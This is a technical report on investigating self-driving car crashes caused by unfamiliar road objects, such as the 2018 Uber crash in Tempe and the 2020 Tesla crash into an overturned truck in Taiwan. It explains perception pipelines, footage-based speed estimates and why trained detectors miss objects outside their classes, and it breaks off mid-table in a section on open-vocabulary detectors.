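# Diagnosing failures of self-driving cars on unfamiliar road objects without the manufacturer's data

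## What an out-of-distribution failure is and what an investigator must decide

In 2020, a Tesla that was steering itself in Taiwan drove into a truck lying on its side across the lane. It was broad daylight, and a person watching the road would have had ample time to stop.

A common explanation for such crashes is that the scene was out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it was unlike the data from which the car's software learned to recognise things. Good test results do not show how the software will behave in such a scene. An out-of-distribution failure is one caused by this mismatch. The explanation is often plausible but hard to prove, because several different faults look identical on video. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the car processes camera images and decides when to brake.

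### From sensor to brake

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as four steps: sense, understand, decide, act. In a car, cameras record frames of pixels, radar records radio echoes, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses to produce a cloud of points. A detector turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops any detection whose score falls below a set threshold. A tracker links detections over time to give each object a heading and a speed, and a prediction stage uses the object's class and track to predict where it is likely to go. The planner compares the predicted paths with the car's own and picks a trajectory, which controllers turn into steering, throttle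 and brake commands.

The sensors, together with the software that produces the list of objects and free space, make up the perception system. Everything after it depends on that list. If the truck never gets onto the list, the planner is working with an empty road, and, as Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, point out, the later stages have no sign that anything is missing. (Some recent designs train one network from camera to steering, and there the stages are harder to separate.)

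A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 left an unusually full public record of such a chain at work. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Uber gave its data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US body that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. The driving system had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor failure on the trip. Its log of the last seconds runs roughly as follows.

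| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | "other" (unknown object) | nowhere; standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere; standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and "other" by turns | standing still and along the next lane by turns |
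| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere; standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "other" | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

Two design rules contributed heavily to the crash, in which Uber's car hit a pedestrian at 39 mph. The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent stops.

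The car was about 74 metres from her 3.9 seconds before impact. By simple arithmetic, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake. A bystander with only the dashcam video could reasonably have concluded that the car never detected her, but it had tracked her for more than five seconds. The changing labels would fit a system that had encountered few people wheeling bicycles across a road away from a crossing, but the log alone isn't enough to establish that. Discarding the tracking history would have done harm whatever caused the labels to change.

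### Who was driving

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the usual engineering standard for classifying how much of the driving a car does. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), of which Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. SAE calls this "partial driving automation"; it is also loosely called driver assistance, which is SAE's name for Level 1. SAE Update's chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) tells Level 2 users, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". A Level 4 system, such as one in a driverless taxi, drives without supervision inside a defined area and set of conditions. The same chart states that Level 4 features "will not require you to take over driving".

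The level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 ten minutes later. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. It is a different system with its own thresholds, so an investigator has to ask about it separately.

The standard also assigns roles according to the system's design, regardless of what people actually do, so a driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver. Every Level 2 crash therefore involves two failures, because the system did not respond to the obstacle and neither did the driver, who was supposed to catch the system's failure.

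Official findings tend to name the driver first. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two Ford Mustang Mach-Es that hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph while using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. For the San Antonio crash, the board gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it named the driver's impairment and distraction, then her speed, then the way Ford had combined its speed control with BlueCruise. That statement omits the system's failure to respond, though the car did not respond there either. At Tempe, the software was supposed to do all the driving on its route, with an Uber employee behind the wheel as a safeguard. The NTSB still gave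 her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. So an official cause that names the driver leaves open whether the perception system also failed.

### Unlike the training data

A detector learns from a training set, typically images in which people have marked and named the objects. The training distribution is what appears in that set and how often. For example, the set has many cars seen from behind, fewer cyclists at night, and quite possibly no sofas.

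*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines this formally. A new input is a "corner case", the paper's term for what this report calls an OOD input, if P(x, y) ≈ 0. Here x is what the sensor records, y is the correct label, and P is the distribution of the training data. Taken literally, the condition is too easy to meet, since no new photograph exactly matches an old one. Applying it requires a measure of whether an input is close enough to the training data. For changes that affect a whole image, Schmidt and colleagues estimate this from the model's internal features, for instance by the distance to the nearest training examples. A different measure could classify some inputs differently.

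An input can be unfamiliar because it contains a new kind of object, such as a sofa on the carriageway. In this case, called semantic shift, the object's label is missing from the training data (P(y) ≈ 0), while the rest of the scene looks ordinary. An input can also be unfamiliar because a known object appears in a new condition, such as a truck in fog. In this case, called covariate shift, the label is in the training data (P(y) > 0), but the image as a whole resembles nothing there (P(x) ≈ 0). The right behaviour differs between the two cases, as *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) explains with a model trained only on sunny scenes. The model should still classify a car in snow as a car, but it should reject a deer, a class absent from its training data, instead of assigning it to a known class.

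The overturned truck doesn't fit these labels well. Its class is known, as with the truck in fog, but only part of the image is unusual, as with the sofa. Schmidt and colleagues would probably call it semantic, since they include "unknown derivatives of known categories" there, and Hodge and colleagues list unexpected object orientation among the causes of semantic shift. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) has a separate heading for known objects with unseen features, such as a vehicle with a large bullbar. For an investigator, it is simpler to ask whether the model had a class for the object. If it did, a correct answer ("truck") was available, and the investigator has to work out why this view of a truck did not produce it. A closed-set detector, which can report only the classes in its training data, treats an object that has no class as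 background.

Being OOD is also different from being outside the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds and weather for which the company designed the system. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, though the model may still not have learned that sign. The way engineers trained the model can also keep it from learning a sign that was in the training data in reasonable numbers. Hodge and colleagues count such a sign as OOD with respect to the model, but it is not OOD under the definition based on training data. The distinction matters because more images might fix a gap in the data but would not necessarily fix bad training.

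Models handle some unfamiliar scenes correctly and fail on some familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) states formally that whether an input counts as OOD depends on the task and the training set, not on what the model does with it. An investigator who has shown that a scene was unfamiliar therefore still has to show that the unfamiliarity caused the crash.

An adversarial attack is a change to the scene or the sensor signal that is designed to make the model err, such as a printed pattern stuck on a road sign or a laser shone at the lidar. An ordinary OOD input, such as a truck that has tipped over by accident, is not designed to fool the model. A pattern made to fool a detector may also be unlike anything in its training data, so finding that the input was unfamiliar does not rule out an attack.

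### A claim about data that outsiders cannot see

Whether an object is out-of-distribution (OOD) therefore depends on the particular training set, which the manufacturer keeps secret. Schmidt and colleagues note that, under their definition, a kind of scene stops being a corner case once engineers add it to the training data. A truck on its side may have been OOD for a car's software in spring and familiar to the version that replaced it in autumn, and no one outside the company could have seen the change.

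Intuition about what is odd is not a reliable guide to what is out of distribution for a model. Schmidt and colleagues mention an earlier classification of driving scenes that treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Objects that are rare on the road can also be common in the training set, because engineers look for rare examples. Conversely, a hardware fault can turn an ordinary truck into an unfamiliar input, since Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images and worn sensor mountings among the causes of covariate shift.

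An outsider can therefore support the claim only indirectly, for instance by showing that such scenes are rare in public driving data, that publicly available models miss the same object, or that the same make of car misses it repeatedly. Each finding makes it more likely that the scene was OOD for that car, but none shows what was in the training set.

### The questions to answer

The chain gives the investigation its order.

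1. Was the system on? This means each feature separately. On the Mach-E a driver can switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, and no recorder in the car stores whether the version of cruise control that follows speed limits was active.
2. Did the sensors pick up the object? At least one of them has to have returned a usable signal from it, early enough to matter. At Tempe the radar did so 5.6 seconds out.
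3. Did the software recognise it as an obstacle? The exact class matters less than one might think. "Unknown object, in my lane" would be enough to stop for, provided that the later stages treat it that way.
4. Did the car act on it? Companies sometimes decide in advance that it should not. Above 65 mph, Ford designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving, because signs and bridges set off too many false alarms.
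5. Where the answer to any of these is no, why? At Level 2 the same question applies to the driver.

An unfamiliar scene is mainly an answer to the fifth question when the chain broke at the third, recognition, or in a prediction that relied on recognition. An investigator can therefore check any OOD explanation by asking whether the car would also have hit an upright truck standing in the same place. It might well have if its cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at motorway speed and its emergency braking was off or had too little confidence in the detection to trigger. In that case, however unfamiliar a truck lying on its side was to the system, that unfamiliarity need not have caused the crash.

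## Reconstructing a crash from video and public reports

The overturned truck in Taiwan is a useful first case because outsiders have footage of the crash from several angles but nothing from inside the car.

The truck tipped over on National Highway 1 near Chiayi at 6:35 a.m. on 1 June 2020, after its driver, Yeh, swerved to avoid a car that had slowed in front of him. It came to rest on its side across the left two of three lanes, with its roof facing oncoming traffic. Yeh got out and stood on the road. At 6:44 a white Tesla Model 3 came down the leftmost lane, passed Yeh as he jumped clear, and drove into the roof of the truck. Neither driver was seriously injured.

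Those times come from Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). According to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*, the county fire bureau received reports at 6:40 of an accident involving a truck and a sedan, so one of the times is probably wrong by a few minutes. In both accounts, the truck had been lying still for minutes when the Tesla arrived.

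### Footage, testimony and the missing log

The traffic cameras show a clear, bright morning and a car that holds its lane without visibly slowing. White smoke comes off its tyres shortly before the impact. Other vehicles go round the truck.

The only source for the car's settings is its driver, a 53-year-old man named Huang. He told the highway police that Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was on at about 110 km/h, and that he had expected the car to detect obstacles and slow down or stop. Reports differ on when he said he braked. Taiwan English News reported that he braked as soon as he saw the truck, which suggests that he had not been looking. Taiwan News reported that he braked once he realised the car was not going to react, which suggests that he had seen the truck and waited. Both are English summaries of a statement to the police, so the difference may only be one of wording. Autoblog's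 *Watch a Model 3 drive straight into a flipped semi* (2020) quotes a rough translation in which Huang mentions only a "vehicle assist system", and notes that this could mean adaptive cruise control alone.

The car's log never became public. CleanTechnica's *The Latest “My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck While On Autopilot” Kerfuffle* noted soon after the crash that nobody had analysed the car's "black box". Brad Templeton's Forbes article *Tesla Autopilot slams into truck; this one is strange* (2020) reports that Tesla declined to comment on whether Autopilot was on. Huang's statement is the only evidence that it was on in the Taiwan crash. In an earlier crash between a Tesla and a truck, at Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB did have access to data downloaded from the car, which indicated that the driver was using both the cruise control and the automatic steering.

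The police were still investigating when the newspapers reported the crash. Neither the police nor any other official body appears to have published a finding since, in English or in Chinese, though the police may well have a file they haven't released. *Incident 218* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still describes the car as "reportedly" on Autopilot and lists three press reports, all from 2020.

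Many outlets covered the crash, but their reports are not independent evidence because they relied on the same footage, the same preliminary police account and the same driver. CleanTechnica, for instance, quotes Taiwan English News, which cites two Taiwanese newspapers. However many articles repeat the claim that Autopilot was on, it comes only from the driver, who had a reason to make it, since it moves some of the blame to the car.

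### Measuring speed from the footage

Huang's figure of 110 km/h is something the footage can check. The dashes of a lane line repeat at a regular interval, and a video has a known number of frames per second, or should have. The investigator picks a point on the car, such as the spot where a front wheel touches the road, and counts the frames it takes to pass from the start of one dash to the start of another. The speed is then

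speed = distance × frames per second ÷ number of frames.

Taiwan's road-marking rules (Taipei City Government, 2022) specify 4-metre dashes and 6-metre gaps for the dashed yellow centre line between opposing directions of traffic, so the pattern repeats every 10 metres. A separate article covers the lines between motorway lanes, so the investigator has to confirm that their spacing is the same. Measuring the dashes at the site or on an aerial photograph is better, because the paint may not match the rule.

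Suppose the interval is 10 metres and the video runs at 30 frames a second. A car that covers one interval in 10 frames is travelling at 108 km/h. A count of 9 frames would give 120 km/h, and 11 would give 98 km/h, so a one-frame mistake, which is easy to make with a small, blurred car, changes the result by 10 to 12 km/h. Counting over a longer stretch reduces this error. If the car covers five intervals, or 50 metres, in 49 frames, its speed is 110 km/h, and a one-frame mistake changes that by only about 2 km/h. The result is then an average over 1.6 seconds, so the whole stretch has to come before the braking starts.

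A wrong frame rate is the more dangerous source of error because it biases every measurement in the same direction. Sites that repost a clip often re-encode it, which can drop or duplicate frames. If the file plays at 30 frames a second but the camera recorded 25, a car doing 90 km/h will appear to be doing 108, however carefully anyone counts. Some traffic cameras print a running clock on the picture, and an investigator can detect the error by counting the frames between its ticks.

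None of the press accounts gives a speed measured this way, so the 110 km/h figure still rests on Huang's account. Even a measurement that matched it would be little evidence of whether Autopilot was on, because a careful driver on an empty road can hold a speed for many seconds nearly as steadily as cruise control does.

### The room needed to stop

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 110 km/h, which is 30.6 metres per second, a car braking firmly at 7 m/s² stops in about 67 metres. A delay of one second before the brakes come on adds 31 metres, for a total of about 97.

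The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking rate. Braking alone would take 93 metres at 5 m/s² and 52 metres at 9 m/s².

If the car brakes too late to stop, it hits the object at a speed equal to the square root of *v*² − 2*ad*, where *d* is the distance to the object when braking starts. The table applies this formula to a car travelling at 110 km/h and braking at 7 m/s².

| Distance from the truck when braking starts | Time until impact | Speed at impact |
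|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.9 s | 87 km/h |
| 30 m | 1.1 s | 82 km/h |
| 40 m | 1.6 s | 70 km/h |
| 47 m | 2.0 s | 60 km/h |
| 67 m | no impact | stops just short |

Published estimates of where the Tesla began to brake differ. Taiwan English News reports that Yeh was 25 to 30 metres from the truck and that smoke came off the tyres as the car reached him. The Drive (2020), a motoring site, gives about the same distance, 100 feet, but says the smoke appeared about two seconds before impact. At 110 km/h, a car under hard braking covers 25 to 30 metres in roughly one second. In two seconds it would cover about 47 metres, or more if the braking was gentler.

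So at least one of the inputs is wrong. Yeh may have been standing further from the truck, the interval may have been one second, not two, or the car may have been slower than Huang said, since a car doing about 80 km/h would take two seconds to cover 30 metres. Counting frames between the first smoke and the impact, on a clip with a verified frame rate, would help narrow this down.

Despite the disagreement, if Huang's speed is roughly right, the car began braking with much less than the 67 metres it needed to stop, and hit the truck at 60 km/h or more. Taiwan News reports that the car did not slow much, which would put the impact speed towards the upper end of the table.

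### How far away the truck was visible

Whether 97 metres was a demanding requirement depends on how far away a person in the car could have seen the truck. Nobody seems to have published a measurement for that stretch of road. A road-design table on the Taipei City Government's legal site provides a rough substitute. It lists the safe stopping sight distance, which is the length of road a driver should be able to see in order to stop in time. For a design speed of 110 km/h, this is 220 metres in one version of the table and 240 metres in the other.

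At 110 km/h, a car covers 220 metres in 7.2 seconds. The driver needs 97 metres to react and stop, which leaves 123 metres, or about four seconds. On these figures, a driver could have glanced away just as the truck came into view, looked back four seconds later, and still stopped in time.

That figure is a design value, not a measurement at the crash site, where the road may have a different design speed. Templeton notes that the road curves to the right there. A driver in the left lane of a right-hand bend looks ahead across the other lanes, where a tall vehicle could hide the truck for a while, although Templeton also describes the traffic as light. Driving the same lane with a camera at windscreen height would show where the crash point first comes into view.

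The behavior of other cars is a cruder test of how visible the truck was. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* describes a vehicle slowing and driving round the truck. A Taiwanese article, *疑似 Tesla 自動駕駛誤判直撞「插進」翻倒的貨車中*, describes several cars ahead of the Tesla changing lanes well before they reached the truck, and others stopping in time after the crash. The cars that came before the crash are better evidence, because the later ones were approaching a truck with a Tesla embedded in it.

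Even the earlier drivers may have been responding to something besides the truck, since Yeh was on the road trying to warn people. Taiwan News also reports a warning sign 100 metres back (it says Huang placed it, but evidently means Yeh), while the Taiwanese article says Yeh had not yet put one out. This disagreement matters for judging Huang, because a sign at that distance would have given a car at 110 km/h a little over three extra seconds to react.

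We can still fairly conclude that attentive drivers had enough warning to avoid the truck. A car in the leftmost lane had to either stop or cross two lanes, since the truck also blocked the middle lane. But other drivers' behaviour doesn't show how the Tesla's software interpreted the scene, because people have little trouble recognising a truck on its side, and it is disputed whether the software could.

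### The man on the road and the late braking

Templeton wonders whether Autopilot was on, because the car did not brake for Yeh. He argues that by 2020 Tesla's vision system should have detected pedestrians almost every time, and that automatic emergency braking, which stays on unless the driver disables it, should also have reacted. He still thinks Autopilot probably was on, because the car held a fairly straight course while its driver was clearly not paying attention. This inference seems reasonable but not strong. Without steering assistance, an inattentive driver would tend to drift eventually, but not necessarily in the few seconds that the cameras caught.

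Yeh's presence also weakens the OOD explanation. A truck seen roof-first is an unusual sight, but a standing man is not, even if a motorway is an odd place for him. If the car missed both, the truck's shape can explain only one of the misses. A cause that explains both then seems more plausible, such as a system that was switched off, a camera fault, or a rule that discounts stationary objects.

However, the footage does not show that the car failed to detect him. He jumped aside, and the software may have tracked him and correctly predicted that he would be out of the way. The Uber car in Tempe, after all, had been tracking the pedestrian it hit.

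The tyre smoke is similarly ambiguous, because it shows hard braking but not whether the driver or the car applied the brakes. Huang says he did. Futurism reports that Electrek, a news site covering electric cars, read the smoke as a sign of automatic emergency braking. The brake lights can't settle the question, since they come on in both cases.

The diagnosis depends on whether Huang or the car braked. If Huang braked, the car may never have registered the truck. If the car braked by itself, its software registered an obstacle a second or two before impact, and the investigator has to explain a late detection rather than a missed one. That obstacle might have been Yeh rather than the truck. A record of the brake pedal would show whether Huang braked, but only the car could hold one.

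### Explanations that the footage cannot test

Within days the press had collected several explanations. One Tesla owner told reporters that the sensors could not make out the overturned truck's odd shape. Other owners suspected its white paint or the sun's reflection. An expert quoted in the China Times thought that Tesla's automatic braking worked only for moving vehicles, which would be a different kind of fault with the same visible result.

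Public facts can narrow the explanation involving the sun. The sun is low in the east early on a June morning, so it would have been to the left of the southbound car. The account on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, also places it there and describes it as an unlikely factor. The sun was not shining straight into the forward cameras, but it may still have lit up the white roof. Templeton cites simulations by Cognata suggesting that the car's camera could have overexposed the image, turning the truck into a featureless blob. He adds that only the car's own video could confirm this. The traffic camera's footage cannot, because that camera had a different exposure and view.

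SemiWiki also suggested that the shrubs on top of the central barrier had interfered with the car's radar. Templeton explains how this could happen. The hedge, like the truck, is stationary and returns radar echoes, and the radar cannot always distinguish an object in the median from one in the left lane. Because the road bends to the right, the hedge is also straight ahead of a car in that lane, and the car must not brake for it. An echo from the truck could therefore be mistaken for one from the hedge. Templeton is still baffled that such a large metal object did not return an echo strong enough to trigger braking, though he notes that the truck's roof was not metal.

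Anyone can check that there are shrubs on the barrier and that the road bends. But roadside footage, however sharp, can't show whether the radar failed to pick out the truck, because it would look the same if the radar had worked and the fault lay elsewhere. Testing for a radar failure requires the car's radar data or, failing that, another car of the same model on the same bend.

SemiWiki concluded more broadly that the crash suggested an "edge case", a situation the system had not met before. This is the OOD explanation in other words, and the footage supports it no better than it supports the shrub explanation. The video can show that the response came late and, with a proper check of the sight lines, how much time there was for an earlier one. It would look the same whether the software had registered a truck, an overhead sign or an empty lane.

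## How a trained detector misses an unfamiliar object

A detector can receive a sharp image of a truck and still report an empty lane. This can happen in the last step, where it labels a region of the image as either one of the object classes it was trained on or "background", meaning the region contains nothing to report.

### From an image region to an empty list

Detectors differ in their details, but many work roughly as follows. A neural network turns the image into features, which are numbers that respond to edges, textures and shapes. It then picks out a large number of rectangular regions that might contain something and computes a raw score for each region and each class, including background. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

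share of class *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all classes *j*,

where *s*ᵢ is the raw score for class *i*. The highest share among the object classes becomes the confidence score. If it falls below the threshold, the detector drops the region.

Suppose an invented detector has three object classes, and one of its regions contains a truck lying on its side.

| Class | Raw score | exp(score) | Share |
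|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.2 | 3.3 | 12% |
| Truck | 1.6 | 5.0 | 17% |
| Pedestrian | −1.0 | 0.4 | 1% |
| Background | 3.0 | 20.1 | 70% |

"Truck" is the highest-scoring object class, but its 17% is below a threshold of 50%, so the detector reports nothing and the planner never receives the score. All three object classes together reach only 30%, so the detector would still miss the object if it combined the scores for "car" and "truck".

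A threshold of 15% would have kept this truck, but also every shadow and bridge that scores 15%, and a car that brakes hard for shadows is dangerous too. Some detectors score each class separately and have no background class. An unfamiliar object leaves all of their scores below the threshold, so they miss it too.

One missed frame does little harm because the tracker keeps tracking an object for a while after the detector misses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Some disturbances, such as the flashing emergency lights in *PaniCar* (2025), make the detector's score fluctuate, so the detector may still find the object in some frames. But an object that looks strange at every distance can score below the threshold in every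 frame, so the tracker never starts tracking it.

### Why training rewards the omission

During training, the software compares the shares for each region with the correct answer and adjusts the network to raise the correct class's share. The usual penalty is −ln(share of the correct class), which pushes each raw score in proportion to its target minus its current share. The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.

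Suppose the region in the table shows a sofa, and the training set has no class for sofas. Nobody has drawn a box around it, so its training label is "background". Training pushes the background score up by an amount proportional to 0.30 and the truck score down by an amount proportional to 0.17. Each further unlabelled sofa pushes the scores in the same direction. Ilyas and colleagues write that detectors "explicitly learn not to detect unlabeled object classes". The test set is usually labelled the same way, so a detector that reported the sofa would be penalised for a false alarm.

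A detector can miss an overturned truck for a different reason. "Truck" is one of its classes, so training on a labelled picture of a truck on its side would raise the truck score. But if the training set has few such pictures, the detector learns little that links a flat, pale roof to trucks, and thousands of walls and signs may have trained it to treat flat, pale surfaces as background.

An unfamiliar object can also get a wrong label with high confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, and its outputs must add up to 1 even when no class fits. Suppose an odd object scores −6 for car and −10 for each of three other classes, including background. All of these scores are low, yet "car" gets 95% confidence. High confidence therefore means that one class scored well above the others, not that the object resembles the training examples. For this reason, some OOD scores,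 which are meant to show how unfamiliar an input is, use the raw scores instead. For avoiding a collision, a confident but wrong "car" may be harmless because the planner should stop for a car as well, but a confident "background" is much worse.

### The strange-pose experiment

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed, using computer graphics, how little it can take to break recognition. The experiment used 30 detailed 3D models of things found in traffic, including a school bus, a trailer truck and a park bench. Each belonged to a class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The experiment tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier that gives a whole picture one of 1,000 labels.

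The researchers first checked that the rendered pictures were realistic enough to test the classifier. When the objects stood upright and turned as if on a turntable, the classifier labelled 83% of the pictures correctly, slightly more than for real ImageNet photographs. The researchers then rotated each object at random about all three axes, varied its position in the frame and its distance from the camera, and repeated this in bright, medium and dark light. For the median object, the classifier was right in 3.09% of the poses. It recognised a school bus from the front extremely well but mislabelled one that had flipped over. Tilting an object by about 8 degrees from a correctly labelled pose could be enough to produce a wrong label.

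The classifier was usually less confident when it was wrong (a median of 0.21) than when it was right (0.41). But it still mistook the 30 objects for 797 different classes with confidence above 0.7.

A car needs a detector rather than a classifier, so Alcorn and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of photographs. For each of the 13 suitable objects out of the original 30, they used 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misread with at least 90% confidence. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of these poses. It correctly identified the trailer truck in 26 of its 1,350 poses and the school bus in 4, but the umbrella in about two thirds. On poses that Inception-v3 had read correctly, YOLOv3 was right 81% of the time, so the two models tended to fail on the same views. This is probably partly because both learned from photographs taken by people, which mostly show buses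 upright. The overlap also gives an outsider some reason to think that a failure in a public model is evidence about a secret one.

The 3.09% can't be read as the chance that a car will recognise an overturned truck, because random rotation produces many poses that would never occur on a road, such as a bus balanced on its nose, and the experiment counts them all equally. The objects were also rendered on a plain background, without the road and traffic that might help or mislead a model. The 75.5% counts any wrong label as a failure, so a detector that called the flipped bus a truck would fail the test even though it would still give the planner an obstacle to avoid.

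Alcorn and colleagues also looked for the same failures in real photographs. They collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and reproduced each one with a 3D model. Where the photograph looked unlike those in ImageNet, the classifier also misclassified 98.3% of the matching renders. This shows that such failures happen with real images, but not how often, because the researchers chose only photographs that the classifier had misclassified.

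They also tried to fix the problem by adding strange poses to the training data of an older classifier, AlexNet. Its error rate on new random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes. If a manufacturer adds a few overturned trucks to its training data, its detector may therefore still miss a different overturned truck, although a much larger and more varied set might work better than these 30 objects did.

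### How much has improved

Later image models handle rotation far better than Inception-v3. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, cite earlier work in which EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses. Inception-v3 failed on about 97% in a different set-up, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in set-up seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The EfficientNet work also found that networks did worst when an object was turned 90 degrees from its usual pose about any axis, and a truck on its side has rolled by 90 degrees.

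Ollikka and colleagues showed people and models pictures of 51 kinds of object and asked them to choose between two names for each picture. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Who or what chose | Correct on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Five vision networks, on average | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |

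The five vision networks were almost perfect on upright objects. The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because EfficientNet failed on them, which made the test harder for similar networks. On the rest, the five networks averaged 80%. Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude are vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. The versions in the table are now old, so the low scores among them are weak evidence about current versions. Gemini's result matters more because it shows that by 2024 a model could recognise rotated objects about as well as people do.

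A newer benchmark, *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), tested 12 vision-language models. On average, they detected an object's rotation 87.8% of the time, but they were poor at estimating how far it had turned. The benchmark rotated objects only about their vertical axis, so it didn't test overturned ones.

These results don't carry over directly to cars. *Vision and Language* (2026) notes that large language models can be too slow or too expensive to run as often as a real-time planner needs. A chatbot's correct description of a dashcam still is weak evidence that the car's own software should have recognised the object.

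Ordinary detectors still do badly with objects outside the classes they were trained on. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran several detectors on 179 real photographs from LostAndFound, a dataset of toys, animals and other objects placed on streets. Faster R-CNN, a closed-set detector, missed the object in 142 of them. Each object covered at least 3,000 pixels, which is larger than many hazards in COOOL, a dataset described in *Vision and Language*. Many of those fit inside 50 by 50 pixels, or 2,500 in all, when the driver begins to react.

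One way to improve such a detector is to give it an extra class for unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues used an image generator to paint odd items into street photographs and trained the detector to label them "unknown". On RoadObstacle, a set of real photographs of road obstacles, a detector trained only on the usual classes found 25.5% of the obstacles, even when a box with any label counted as a success. A detector trained with the extra class found 85.2%, but false alarms rose from 144 to 471.

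On RoadAnomaly, a collection of web pictures with scenes such as a flock of sheep, the detector found 57.3% of the objects, down from 60.9%, but its false alarms fell from 6,772 to 1,222. The method seems to help most when the painted objects resemble the ones the detector later has to find. Most of the painted scenes had a few isolated items on a road.

Rotated objects are no longer a general obstacle to image recognition, but a standard road detector can still miss most objects outside the categories it was trained to detect. There appears to be no recent public test of current detectors on overturned trucks, so it is unclear how much the progress on rotated objects would help a present-day car.

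### Asking whether space is filled

Another approach, occupancy prediction, detects objects without identifying them. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each one is occupied. An overturned truck fills about as much space as an upright one, so the planner can avoid it without a label. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mentions UniAD, a research model that combines occupancy prediction with tracking and motion forecasting.

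This solves the problem of the missing class, but it still depends on training data when the cells come from camera images. The network has to infer depth and solidity from appearance, which it learned to do from particular scenes, so a featureless white roof may cause errors just as it does in a detector. Each cell also has a threshold, so a truck whose cells score too low is missed as completely as the truck in the softmax example. Small debris may fill only part of a cell.

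The planner may also need to know more than whether a space is filled. A plastic bag and a lump of concrete can fill the same cells, and the cells alone do not show which way an object will move. At Tempe, the Uber software expected the object it labeled "other" to stay where it was.

Lidar gives the software better information about geometry because it measures distance directly instead of inferring it. A truck's side or roof returns many points across its surface, whatever the truck's orientation. Li and colleagues expect this geometry to help with unfamiliar objects, but point out that real scans are sparse, incomplete and uneven in density.

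The sparseness of lidar points matters most for small objects. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams are about 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres. At that distance, an overturned truck 2.5 metres high would return about seven rows of points, while debris 20 centimetres high might return one row or none. The software must then separate obstacle points from those on the road surface, spray or exhaust. If it uses a closed-set detector trained on lidar scans, it can discard an unfamiliar cluster of points for the same reason that a camera detector discards an unfamiliar region.

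### Searching by description

An open-vocabulary detector has no fixed list of classes. It learns from pictures paired with text and scores each region of an image by how well it matches a phrase, so a user can ask for "sofa" or "overturned truck" without retraining the model.

On the 179 photographs where Faster R-CNN missed 142 objects, an open-vocabulary detector called Grounding DINO missed only 12 when prompted with the phrase that worked best. But Mütze and colleagues found that small changes in wording had large effects, and that a phrase that worked for one detector could fail with another.

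| Phrase given to the detector | Missed by Grounding DINO | Missed by YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 | 157 |
| "object . animal . person" | 12 | 95 |
| "object on the street" | 17 | 46 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 61 | 170 |
| "something on the street" | 79 | 139 |

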